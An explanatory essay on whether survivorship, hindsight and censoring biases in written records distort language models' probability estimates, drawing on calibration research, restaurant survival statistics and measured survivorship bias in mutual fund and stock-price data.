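# How survivorship and hindsight biases in written records affect language model uncertainty

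## Calibration and the two biases in the written record

Large language models learn to predict text from web pages, books, news and scientific papers, and people now ask them for probabilities as well as facts. Authors write more about ventures that worked than about ventures that folded, and when they describe the past they already know how it turned out. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that passed some selection, such as the firms that still exist. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more predictable once you know it. Whether either bias distorts the probabilities that language models give is a separate and harder question.

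There are good figures, for example, on how likely a new American restaurant is to last five years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the private businesses that opened in March 2013 and found that 55.3% of those in accommodation and food services were still operating five years later, compared with 50.6% across all industries. Axios (2025) reported from the bureau's data that 51.6% of businesses of every kind that opened in the year to March 2019 lasted five years.

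Most writing about restaurants consists of reviews, chef profiles, opening announcements and the occasional article about a beloved diner closing, rather than survival statistics. A 2003 television advertisement claimed that nine out of ten restaurants fail in their first year, and this false belief persisted. Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, checked the claim against a near-complete government census covering 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western states. About 17% failed in the first year, slightly fewer than among other service businesses, and the median restaurant lasted about 4.5 years.

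A median of 4.5 years means that fewer than half survived five years, compared with the bureau's 55.3%. The two figures describe different groups. The bureau's sector includes hotels and chains, while Luo and Stark excluded chains and other multi-site businesses, which tend to survive longer. A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a whole class of comparable cases, depends on which class one picks.

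### How a language model comes to give a probability

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, which is trained on a very large amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The procedure does not check whether the text is true, so it trains the model to predict the next word of a false advertisement in the same way as that of a federal table.

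A base model continues the text it is given, so it might follow the restaurant question with a second question, as in a questionnaire. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual steps as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to respond to instructions, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes its answers towards those that people prefer. Chatbots are post-trained models, so an error in their probabilities may come from the original training text or from post-training.

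There are three places to look for a model's uncertainty, and the most direct is its token probabilities. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from US population statistics and illustrates the method with a drug-use survey question about whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. If a model gives the token A a probability of 0.01 and the token B 0.03, with the rest spread over other continuations, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 25% for yes. Because models can favour an answer for its position in the list, the researchers also shuffle the labels and average the results.

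Some companies do not release token probabilities. One can instead put the same question to the model many times and count the answers, but precise estimates are expensive because even a hundred repeats leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points. The other option is to ask the model for the probability directly.

These methods can give quite different results for the same model. On the simpler questions in the test by Plečko and colleagues, the best models averaged 22 points out of 100 when the researchers read the answer tokens, and 41 when they asked for a probability directly. (A score of zero is no better than uniform guessing, and 100 is statistically indistinguishable from the survey.) Researchers also disagree about which method is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites separate studies favouring stated probabilities, token probabilities and agreement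 among repeated answers, and finds that which method comes out best can depend on the measure used to compare them, even for identical answers. Stated confidence also shifts with the wording of the prompt, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). A report that a model "gives 70%" is therefore incomplete without the method used to get the number.

### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

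Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of those days. A single day is not enough to judge whether the forecaster is calibrated.

Calibration can fail in more than one way, as an invented example can show. Three forecasters each judge whether ten new restaurants will be open in five years. All three think restaurants 1 to 5 look stronger than restaurants 6 to 10, and they differ only in the probabilities they assign.

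| Restaurant | Open after five years? | Bold | Hopeful | Sober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | no | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | yes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | yes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | no | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | no | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | no | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *Directional error* | | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
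| *Expected calibration error* | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Directional error is the average of forecast minus outcome, counting a survival as 1 and a closure as 0. Half the restaurants survived. The hopeful forecaster's forecasts averaged 0.7, so the directional error is +0.2, which means they overestimated the chance of survival. The bold forecaster's forecasts averaged 0.5, so the directional error is zero.

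Yet the bold forecaster did badly. Of the five restaurants given a 90% chance of surviving, only three did, and two of the five given a 10% chance survived. If we treat the forecasts as ten yes-or-no answers, each given with 90% confidence, six were right. The forecaster was overconfident, meaning that the probabilities were closer to either 0 or 1 than the forecaster's accuracy justified. The 90% forecasts were too high and the 10% forecasts were too low, so the errors cancel in the average, and a check for directional error alone misses them.

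Expected calibration error, or ECE, catches them. One sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of forecasts. The bold forecaster predicts 0.9 where the observed frequency is 0.6, and 0.1 where it is 0.4. The gap is 0.3 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.30.

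The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The sober forecaster has a Brier score of 0.24. The other two score 0.24 plus the square of their calibration gap, which adds 0.04 for the hopeful one and 0.09 for the bold one. Someone who knew nothing about restaurants and wrote 50% ten times would score 0.25, better than both of them. That person would also have an ECE of zero, so a good ECE doesn't show that a forecaster can tell stronger restaurants from weaker ones. The Brier score does reflect the sober forecaster's ability to do so, but only by 0.01.

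ECE is also sensitive to binning and sample size. If all ten of the bold forecasts go into one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.5, and the ECE drops from 0.30 to zero. Small samples tend to raise the ECE instead. Among five restaurants, the survival rate can be 40% or 60% but never 50%, so even a justified forecast of 50% shows a gap of at least ten percentage points. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the usual estimate as biased and tending to overstate the error. For a precise calibration curve for a medical risk model, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) repeats a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not, far more than the ten restaurants used here to illustrate the arithmetic.

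ECE also doesn't show the direction of miscalibration. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench* that a model with an ECE of five points could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. The difference matters for decisions. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart-disease risk that ranked British patients about equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the well-calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other would have selected 206.

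Both faults can occur together. In another of their examples, a model for coronary artery disease predicted risks for Austrian patients that were too high on average and too extreme. The calibration slope measures this extremeness and falls below 1 when forecasts are too spread out. The coronary model's slope was 0.63, and the bold restaurant forecaster's would be about 0.18.

### Biases in the record, and one in the test

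A famous example of survivorship bias comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work on damage to military aircraft around 1943. Wald had counts of hits only for the planes that came back. In one worked example, 60 of those planes had been hit, and another 20 planes never returned. If enemy fire downed all 20 and every hit was equally dangerous, his method puts the chance of surviving a single hit at about 85%. According to Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, there is very little evidence for the popular story that Wald then told the military to armour the engines.

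Luo and Stark had the same problem. Their records start in 1992, and any restaurant already open by then had survived for an unknown number of years. They knew of no unbiased way to include these restaurants, so they estimated survival only from those that opened later.

Hindsight bias can distort a written record even when no cases are missing. Suppose every restaurant that closed got a newspaper article. A reporter who knows that a bistro closed in its second year will find warning signs, such as the quiet side street and the overlong menu, and may never mention the bistro two doors down that had both and did fine. Readers of the whole archive could count the closures correctly and still think that anyone could have predicted them.

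Reporting bias is a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A local paper will report a kitchen fire but not an uneventful dinner service. Unlike Wald's lost bombers, the uneventful dinners were there to be observed, but nobody thought them worth writing about. Publication bias is a similar problem in research, where positive results reach print more often than null results. If five teams test whether a redesigned menu raises sales, and only the team that finds an effect publishes, the literature contains one successful trial and omits the four that found no effect.

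In forecast testing, lookahead bias is the use of information from after the date the forecast is supposed to be made. Suppose someone asks a model with a 2025 training cutoff, the date its training text ends, to "predict" whether a restaurant that opened in 2018 would reach 2023. The training text may include the restaurant's closing notice, so a high score on such questions could reflect recall and be weak evidence of forecasting ability.

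If models absorb the slant of their text, missing failures may bias their forecasts of success upwards, while tidy retrospective stories may make forecasts overconfident by pushing them towards 0 and 1. This is only a guess, and the slant can also run towards failure. The most repeated statistic about restaurants overstates how often they fail, so researchers need to measure the direction of the slant for each subject.

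### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument that biased text produces biased forecasts depends on three claims: that the written record is biased, that models are miscalibrated, and that the bias causes the miscalibration. A biased record might do no harm, for instance if a model has learned both the bureau's survival table and the nine-in-ten legend and answers from the table. Models can also be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to who wrote what.

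Showing that the record is biased requires a full count to compare it with. Luo and Stark had such a count and used it to refute one widespread belief. Measuring the bias of restaurant writing as a whole would also require sampling the texts and counting how many of the restaurants in them failed.

Showing that a model is miscalibrated requires comparing its probabilities with real frequencies or with outcomes it could not have seen. The survey test by Plečko and colleagues makes such a comparison, and the models of the time did poorly. On a set of the harder questions, giving the overall average for every subgroup would have earned 46 points out of 100, and no model did clearly better. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics on company finance, pay and health, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more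 than ten employees. Many were obscure enough that the answer was unlikely to be in print. The models' estimates were about as good as those based on five random draws from the real data, and their confidence bore little relation to their accuracy. Neither study shows why the models fell short, and lack of information would explain much of it without any slant in the text.

The causal claim requires the most evidence. The cleanest experiment would train two models in the same way on texts that differ only in how many failures they include, then compare their forecasts. An easier approach is to find out when in training an error first appears. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. For three of them, the training data are known and the developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Cho and Koshiyama compared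 eleven base models with their chat versions, but their score measures whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to 100, not whether they match real outcomes.

An error already present in the base model could come from the training text, while one that appears only after post-training points to post-training as the cause. Post-training is a serious rival explanation because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training makes their calibration worse. Even an error in the base model could have causes other than the two biases. The training text may have held too little on the subject, or the model may handle direct questions poorly because it is built to continue text. Of the three claims, the causal one has the least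 direct evidence.

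## Why a model can match its text and still misjudge the world

Base models are often well calibrated on questions of fact, even though their training does not aim at calibration and only raises the probability of whichever token came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, which also suggests where calibration should fail.

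### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

The researchers sample 50 answers to each question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and these all count as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

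Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. If we simplify each question to "right answer or wrong answer", the model's average loss on these questions is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. The gain is small, but the model can get it with a single rule ("at 70% confidence, lower the top answer to 60%") that covers every such question and requires no new knowledge of geography. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should not leave "easy wins" like this unused.

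The paper proves part of the argument, which is that any model, on any set of questions, is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The claim that real training finds these adjustments is an assumption with partial theoretical support. A model writes one token at a time, so to lower the probability of its top answer, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer exists. That should be easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, which is plausible for questions about capital cities and less so for long calculations.

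Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion more simply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The slope of the loss at a factor of 1 equals the gap between how often the model produces those outputs and how often they occur in the training text. If the slope isn't zero, some other factor would lower the loss, so a model whose loss can't be lowered this way has no gap. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.

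Nakkiran and colleagues tested their version on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They ran more than 650 evaluations, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Post-trained versions were often overconfident, which matches the earlier work summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

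Base models also lost their calibration when they worked through maths problems step by step before answering. This fits the idea that calibration depends on a model predicting its own answer, which it can't do before working through the problem. Oddly, the base models became underconfident. Their most common answer to school maths problems was almost always right, but it made up only a small plurality of the 50 samples. The researchers tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict a model's final answers from the question alone, using five sizes of one Qwen model. Calibration tended to be bad where the add-on did badly.

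This is good evidence about short factual answers but weaker evidence about forecasts. The tests did not cover probabilities that a model writes out, such as "70%". Many current assistants also reason at length before they give a probability, and the theory no longer predicts calibration when they do.

### Calibrated to which text?

The theory implies calibration only on the distribution of text that the model learned from. Models aren't trained on trivia alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training text is large and varied enough for models to behave as if it had included the test questions. This works well for trivia because most texts that name the capital of France name Paris, so a model that matches the text also matches the world. They expect an exception in TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where the familiar answer is false. Kalai and colleagues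 also note that base models may reproduce the factual errors in their training text.

A model can learn a wrong rate from an archive in which every sentence is true, so the error isn't visible on the page as a false belief would be. Suppose the archive is a thousand accurate profiles of restaurants that thrived. A model that matched it perfectly would predict that any new restaurant was very likely to thrive. It would have no calibration error on further profiles from the same magazines, but its predictions would be poor for restaurants on an actual high street. The training loss would never reveal the problem, because the restaurants that closed do not appear in the archive.

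### Selection moves the average

A toy model shows how large the gap can become. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real archive. Suppose that a share $p$ of all ventures succeed, and that writers cover each success with probability $a$ and each failure with probability $b$. Out of $N$ ventures, the archive then contains $Npa$ successes and $N(1-p)b$ failures. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success in the text, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

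$$\underbrace{\frac{pa}{(1-p)b}}_{\text{odds in text}} = \underbrace{\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{true odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{a}{b}}_{\text{reporting ratio}}$$

The reporting ratio is the share of successes that writers cover divided by the share of failures they cover. Among 1,000 ventures with a true success rate of 10%, 100 succeed and 900 fail. If writers cover 20% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the ratio is 2, and the archive has 20 successes and 90 failures, a success rate of 18%. If they cover 40% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the ratio is 20, and the archive has 40 successes and 18 failures, a success rate of 69%.

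The formula also works when counting articles instead of ventures. If each success gets ten articles on average and each failure gets one, the ratio is 10, even though every venture gets some coverage.

| Reporting ratio | Rate in text if the true rate is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
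| 20 | 69% | 95% | 99% |

The easy-wins argument now implies that training will reward a false estimate. On the archive with a 69% success rate, a model that gave each venture its true 10% chance of success would have an average loss of 1.62, while a model that gave each venture 69% would have an average loss of 0.62. Training would favour the second model, even though it overestimates the true chance by 59 percentage points.

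More text of the same kind would not help. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) analyses a closely related case in datasets used to train language systems. In this case, a collector discards a share $r$ of the negative examples that contain a certain word. If the true rate among examples with that word is 50% positive, the rate in the collected data is $1/(2-r)$. Discarding half of those negatives makes it two thirds, the same as a reporting ratio of 2 in the table. A larger sample reduces the random error around two thirds but never moves the estimate back towards one half.

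When failures are reported more often than successes, the ratio falls below 1 and the error changes sign. Suppose that a restaurant kitchen catches fire on one evening in a thousand, and that local papers report every fire but only one in a thousand of the uneventful evenings. A million evenings then produce 1,000 articles about fires and 999 about quiet dinners. Judging by the articles, about half of all dinner services end in a fire. A model trained on both these articles and the magazine profiles could greatly overestimate both a restaurant's chance of business success and its risk of fire.

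You can't tell from the text alone which ratio produced it. A 69% success rate in an archive could come from a true rate of 10% and a ratio of 20, a true rate of 53% and a ratio of 2, or a true rate of 69% and no slant. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty in case-control studies, where they recruit people according to whether they have a disease. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the standard result for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. Sampling by outcome shifts the baseline by the logarithm of the ratio between the two sampling probabilities, and you can't recover the true baseline without knowing those probabilities.

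More encouragingly, the result also shows that the estimated effects of the risk factors stay correct. If writers choose restaurants based only on whether the restaurants survived, a model could still learn from the archive how much cheap rent improves the odds of survival. It would rank restaurants sensibly but get the overall survival rate wrong. The estimated effects can be wrong too if writers' choices also depend on the rent, or on anything else that predicts survival.

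### Hindsight widens the spread

Selection determines which cases get into the record, but writers who know how a case ended also describe it differently. Economics has a simple model of this hindsight effect. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports that stopped in 1979. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure added, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction. Their guesses tended to fall between the first group's predictions and the actual figure. Telling some of them the first group's average after each guess did not reduce the bias, but letting students trade on their judgements in a market cut it by about half.

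Camerer and colleagues describe such guesses as a weighted average of what someone without the answer would predict and what someone with the answer knows. For an event that either happens ($y=1$) or doesn't ($y=0$), this becomes

$$q = (1-w)f + wy$$

where $f$ is the probability that a good forecaster would have given in advance, $q$ is the probability that a later account implies, and $w$ is the weight of hindsight. With $w=0$ the writer sets the outcome aside completely. With $w=1$ the writer assumes that everyone could have seen it coming.

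In another example with invented numbers, the foresight probability is 30% and $w$ is 0.6. If the event happened, the later account implies a probability of 0.4 × 30% + 60% = 72%. If it didn't, the account implies 0.4 × 30% = 12%. Events that deserve a 30% forecast happen 30% of the time, so the average over all the accounts is 0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 12% = 30%. Hindsight therefore widens the spread without changing the mean, whereas selection changes the mean. The accounts would also look like excellent forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.03 against 0.21 for the foresight probability, because they already incorporate the outcome.

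This spread may not carry over to events whose outcome the model doesn't know. Suppose a model has learned only from such accounts and gets a question about a new event with the same 30% evidence. Nothing in the question indicates whether to imitate the 72% accounts or the 12% accounts. If the model reproduces them in proportion, it will write "72%" three times in ten and "12%" the rest of the time, regardless of what will happen. Averaging many answers gives 30%, so the hindsight does no harm, but a single answer is an overconfident forecast with an expected Brier score of 0.29. If the software always returns the most likely answer, it returns 12% every time, and the spread becomes a consistent underestimate of 18 points.

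Few writers give numerical probabilities for past events. They call a closure "inevitable" or a success "unlikely", and a model has to learn from usage what probabilities these words imply. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models and people attach to such words. It finds that most models' numbers are higher than people's, and attributes the structure of the models' scale to the distribution of probability language in pretraining text. When a model writes a probability, it is partly imitating how people write about probability, so hindsight bias in their writing could affect the number.

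Writers' choice of details may matter more. In an invented example based on the earlier bistro on a quiet side street, 60 of 100 restaurants on side streets close, as do 40 of 100 on busy corners. Every restaurant gets an article, so no cases are missing. But writers mention the side street in every story about a closure there and in only one in five stories about survivors. Among the articles that mention a side street, 60 report a closure and 8 report survival, a closure rate of 88%. If writers likewise credit busy corners for success, mentioning them in every story about a survivor there and in only one in five stories about closures, the closure rate among articles that mention a busy corner is 12%.

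A model that learned from these articles would forecast 88% and 12% for new restaurants, when the correct forecasts are 60% and 40%. The average is still 50%, but the individual forecasts are overconfident. The selection formula gives these forecasts when applied to details with a ratio of 5. In this case, the distortion carries over to unknown outcomes because a new restaurant's location is already known.

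Hindsight bias also seems to affect how people judge future risk. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* presents a formal model in which people who forget how little they knew underestimate volatility, the size of price swings. In an experiment with 66 students in Mannheim, hindsight bias lowered volatility estimates. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more hindsight bias performed worse. This is only an analogy for language models, because they don't learn by misremembering their own earlier forecasts.

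### Outcomes that are still missing

Both toy models assume that every case already has an outcome, but many cases don't, and the ones that do are not a random sample. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) looks at events that could happen at any time before a deadline. An event that happens early is recorded as a "yes" at once, but nobody can record a "no" until the deadline has passed. Statisticians call the outcomes that are still unknown "censored".

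If 1,000 events each have a 30% chance of happening within thirty years, spread evenly over the period, about 100 will have happened after ten years. None of the others can count as a "no" yet, so all the settled cases are events that occurred. Lehmann gives the example of the thirty-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. The Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019 reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast chance of anything above 6.7 was under 10%. The forecasts run until 2038, so judging them by Ridgecrest now leaves out the earthquakes that haven't happened yet and can make the forecast chances look too low.

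Lehmann also simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Even this perfect forecaster appeared to guess too low whenever some deadlines were still in the future. Lehmann also collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Only 35 of these events, such as the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had settled before a deadline that was still in the future. Those 35 events, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts.

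The remedy is to drop every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is already known. Lehmann warns that forecasters or models that train on unfiltered feedback may forecast worse. A general archive of text is harder to clean, because most of what it reports was never posed as a question with a deadline. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news also favours events that happen over dull ones that, as expected, do not. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so anyone who builds questions from later news will seldom ask about the period when its revenue was zero.

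Censoring can also favour "no", the opposite of the bias in the magazine profiles. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so anyone looking back from 2025 could only have found the answer "no". Similarly, a restaurant that opened last year may already have closed but cannot yet have lasted five years, so every settled case among recent openings is a failure.

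Forecasting tests have this problem too. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set had resolved early and at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew when the answers were collected.

### The text also contains the correction

A serious objection to this argument is that a capable model could learn both the bias and its correction from the training text. That text includes the chef profiles, but also federal survival tables, papers that debunk the nine-in-ten legend, and many articles that explain survivorship bias with a drawing of a bomber.

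The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives this objection some support. They argue that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of text at once if it can tell them apart. A model that predicts about 51% in a statistical release and a full dining room in a chef profile has a lower loss on both than one that makes the same compromise prediction in each. Training on profiles therefore need not distort the model's predictions in statistical tables, but training on tables also need not make it less optimistic in profiles, where optimistic predictions match the text. The same network can keep both patterns, and its forecast depends on which kind of text the question resembles. "What share of new restaurants survive five years?" looks like the start of a table. A message about a sister's plan to open a ramen bar next spring looks more like a blog post or an advice column.

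A model may also fail to use a rate that is available to it. In the tests by Cho and Koshiyama, models repeated a base rate accurately when the scenario stated it, but most leaned towards optimism when they had to infer a probability themselves. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found a starker case of familiar text interfering with a task. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher, which has a single correct answer. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

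GPT-4 dates from 2023, and reasoning has since fixed some failures of this sort. Kalai and colleagues describe one model that miscounted the letters in a word and a related reasoning model that spelled the word out and counted correctly. A reasoning model could in principle correct its estimate for the ramen bar in a similar way, by recalling the survival table and adjusting for the fact that the success stories are a selected sample.

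A model can learn from an explanation of survivorship bias which way to correct its estimate, but not by how much. When 69% of the ventures in the text succeeded, the true success rate is 31% if successes are 5 times as likely to be written about as failures, 10% if they are 20 times as likely, and 4% if they are 50 times as likely. Choosing between these rates requires a full count of the ventures, or of sufficiently similar ones. Such counts exist for restaurants, but the only evidence on what share of home-built boats reach the water may be blogs by people who finished one. Correcting for hindsight is harder in one respect, because it requires forecasts written before the outcome, and most events never had any.

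The distortion therefore survives in a capable model only if the true rate is absent from the text, the question doesn't prompt the model to use it, or the model adjusts by the wrong amount. Post-training must also leave the error in place. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors copied from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But a trainer can recognize a conspiracy theory as false immediately, whereas a 69% forecast for one new venture looks reasonable until someone has counted how other ventures turned out.

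## Finance: measured effects of missing failures

Finance is one of the few fields where people have measured the effect of missing failures. A fund publishes its returns for as long as it is open, and a listed share has a price on every trading day. A researcher who tracks down old directories and price lists can therefore add the failures back to the data and see how much the average changes.

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, measured survivorship bias in American mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares. Their list covers every known diversified share fund from January 1962 to December 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, mostly by merging into another fund (417) or liquidating (258). The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The researchers found no returns for 53 of the funds without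 a known closing date, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source, so the paper's figures probably understate the bias.

Deleting closed funds from a database also hides how widely returns varied, as this invented example shows. Ten funds run for a year. Seven return 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10% and stay open. The other three return −8, −3 and 2% and close, and the company that sells the database deletes them.

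| | All ten funds | Seven survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4% | 7% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 5.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Worst return | −8% | 4% |
| Share of funds that lost money | 20% | 0% |

The survivors' mean is three points too high, and their spread is less than half what it should be. A bell curve fitted to the seven survivors gives a fund about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing money. Correcting the mean but keeping the survivors' spread raises that chance to only about 2%. A curve fitted to all ten funds gives 23%, close to the two in ten that did lose money. A forecaster can therefore get the average return right and still badly underestimate the chance of a loss.

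Among real funds, the riskier kinds close more often. In the data of Carhart and colleagues, 4.5% of aggressive growth funds disappeared each year, compared with 2.9% of long-term growth funds, so a list of survivors over-represents the less risky kinds. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed more generally that selecting securities by survival creates a false relationship between their returns and their risk.

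### Longer samples have a larger annual error

To measure the bias, Carhart and colleagues took every sample that someone could have assembled from their data, such as a five-year sample in 1972 or a ten-year sample in 1985, and kept only the funds still operating at the end of each. The survivors' average annual return was too high by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and 1.06 over the full 34 years.

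These errors are per year, but they still grow with sample length because of how funds close. Suppose a fund closes when its combined return over the past two years is too low. A return from the last year of the sample counts toward only one such test, together with the year before. A return from an earlier year counts toward two, one with the year before and one with the year after, so a bad result had two chances to remove the fund from the sample. Longer samples contain a larger share of years that count toward two tests.

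The researchers simulated two cases, with 3.5% of funds closing each year. When funds closed because of a single year's result, the bias was 0.40 points whatever the length of the sample, because each year's returns were filtered only once. When funds closed because of their results over ten years, the bias was 0.14 points in one-year samples and 0.73 in thirty-year samples. American funds are more like the second case, since earlier work had found that returns from at least three years back affect survival.

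Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and used merger terms to calculate what investors in merged funds received. An earlier working paper by Carhart (1997), also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that the effects of survivorship vary with the type of test, the form of survivorship and the length of the sample. More recently, the fund company Dimensional, in *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, compared the alpha (the return after adjusting for risk) of American share funds from 1991 to 2020. The median was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds, so counting only survivors understated the shortfall by about two fifths.

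### Do winners keep winning?

A sample that includes only survivors can also make past returns seem to predict future returns when they do not. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed this with numerical examples in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*.

In a simplified industry, half the funds gain or lose 10% each year on a coin toss, and the other half gain or lose 1%. Any fund that loses more than 5% in a year closes. After two years, the only volatile funds left have gained 10% twice. Although nobody in the industry has any skill, the surviving volatile funds look reliably better than the steady ones.

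A different closing rule produces the opposite illusion, that losing funds tend to recover. Suppose a volatile fund closes only after losing 10% two years in a row. Then every volatile fund that lost money in the first year and is still open must have gained in the second, while only half of those that gained in the first year gained again.

Carhart and colleagues tested which effect was stronger in practice. Each year they sorted funds into ten groups by past performance and followed the groups for another year. Past winners did better than past losers in the full data, and the gap shrank when the researchers kept only the funds that lasted to the end of 1995. Survivor data therefore made success look less persistent than it was. (Known patterns in share returns explained most of the persistence, so even the full data were weak evidence of skill.)

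### The last return of a failed company

Most academic work on American shares relies on a database from the Center for Research in Security Prices, or CRSP. *Rewriting CRSP's History* (Schwarz, Walter and Weiss, 2026) found that 34% of the articles in five leading finance journals over 25 years used CRSP returns. The database included failed companies but often lacked their final loss. *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) found that correct final returns were unavailable for most of the shares that exchanges had removed for bankruptcy and other negative reasons since 1962. Investors generally didn't expect these removals, so earlier prices didn't reflect the loss. Shumway used over-the-counter prices, from trading outside the exchanges, and found that the missing losses were large.

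Leaving out one failed company's return can considerably overstate a portfolio's gain. A portfolio might have 100 equal holdings, 99 of which gain 1% in a month while the last company goes bankrupt. If the bankrupt company's final return is blank and the researcher skips it, the portfolio appears to gain 1%. Replacing the blank with −30%, the usual correction following Shumway's work, reduces the gain to 0.69%. Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that −55% was the right figure for failures on Nasdaq, which would reduce the gain to 0.44%.

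In a well-known finding, researchers had reported that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones. After Shumway and Warther filled in the missing losses, they found no evidence that this size effect had ever existed there.

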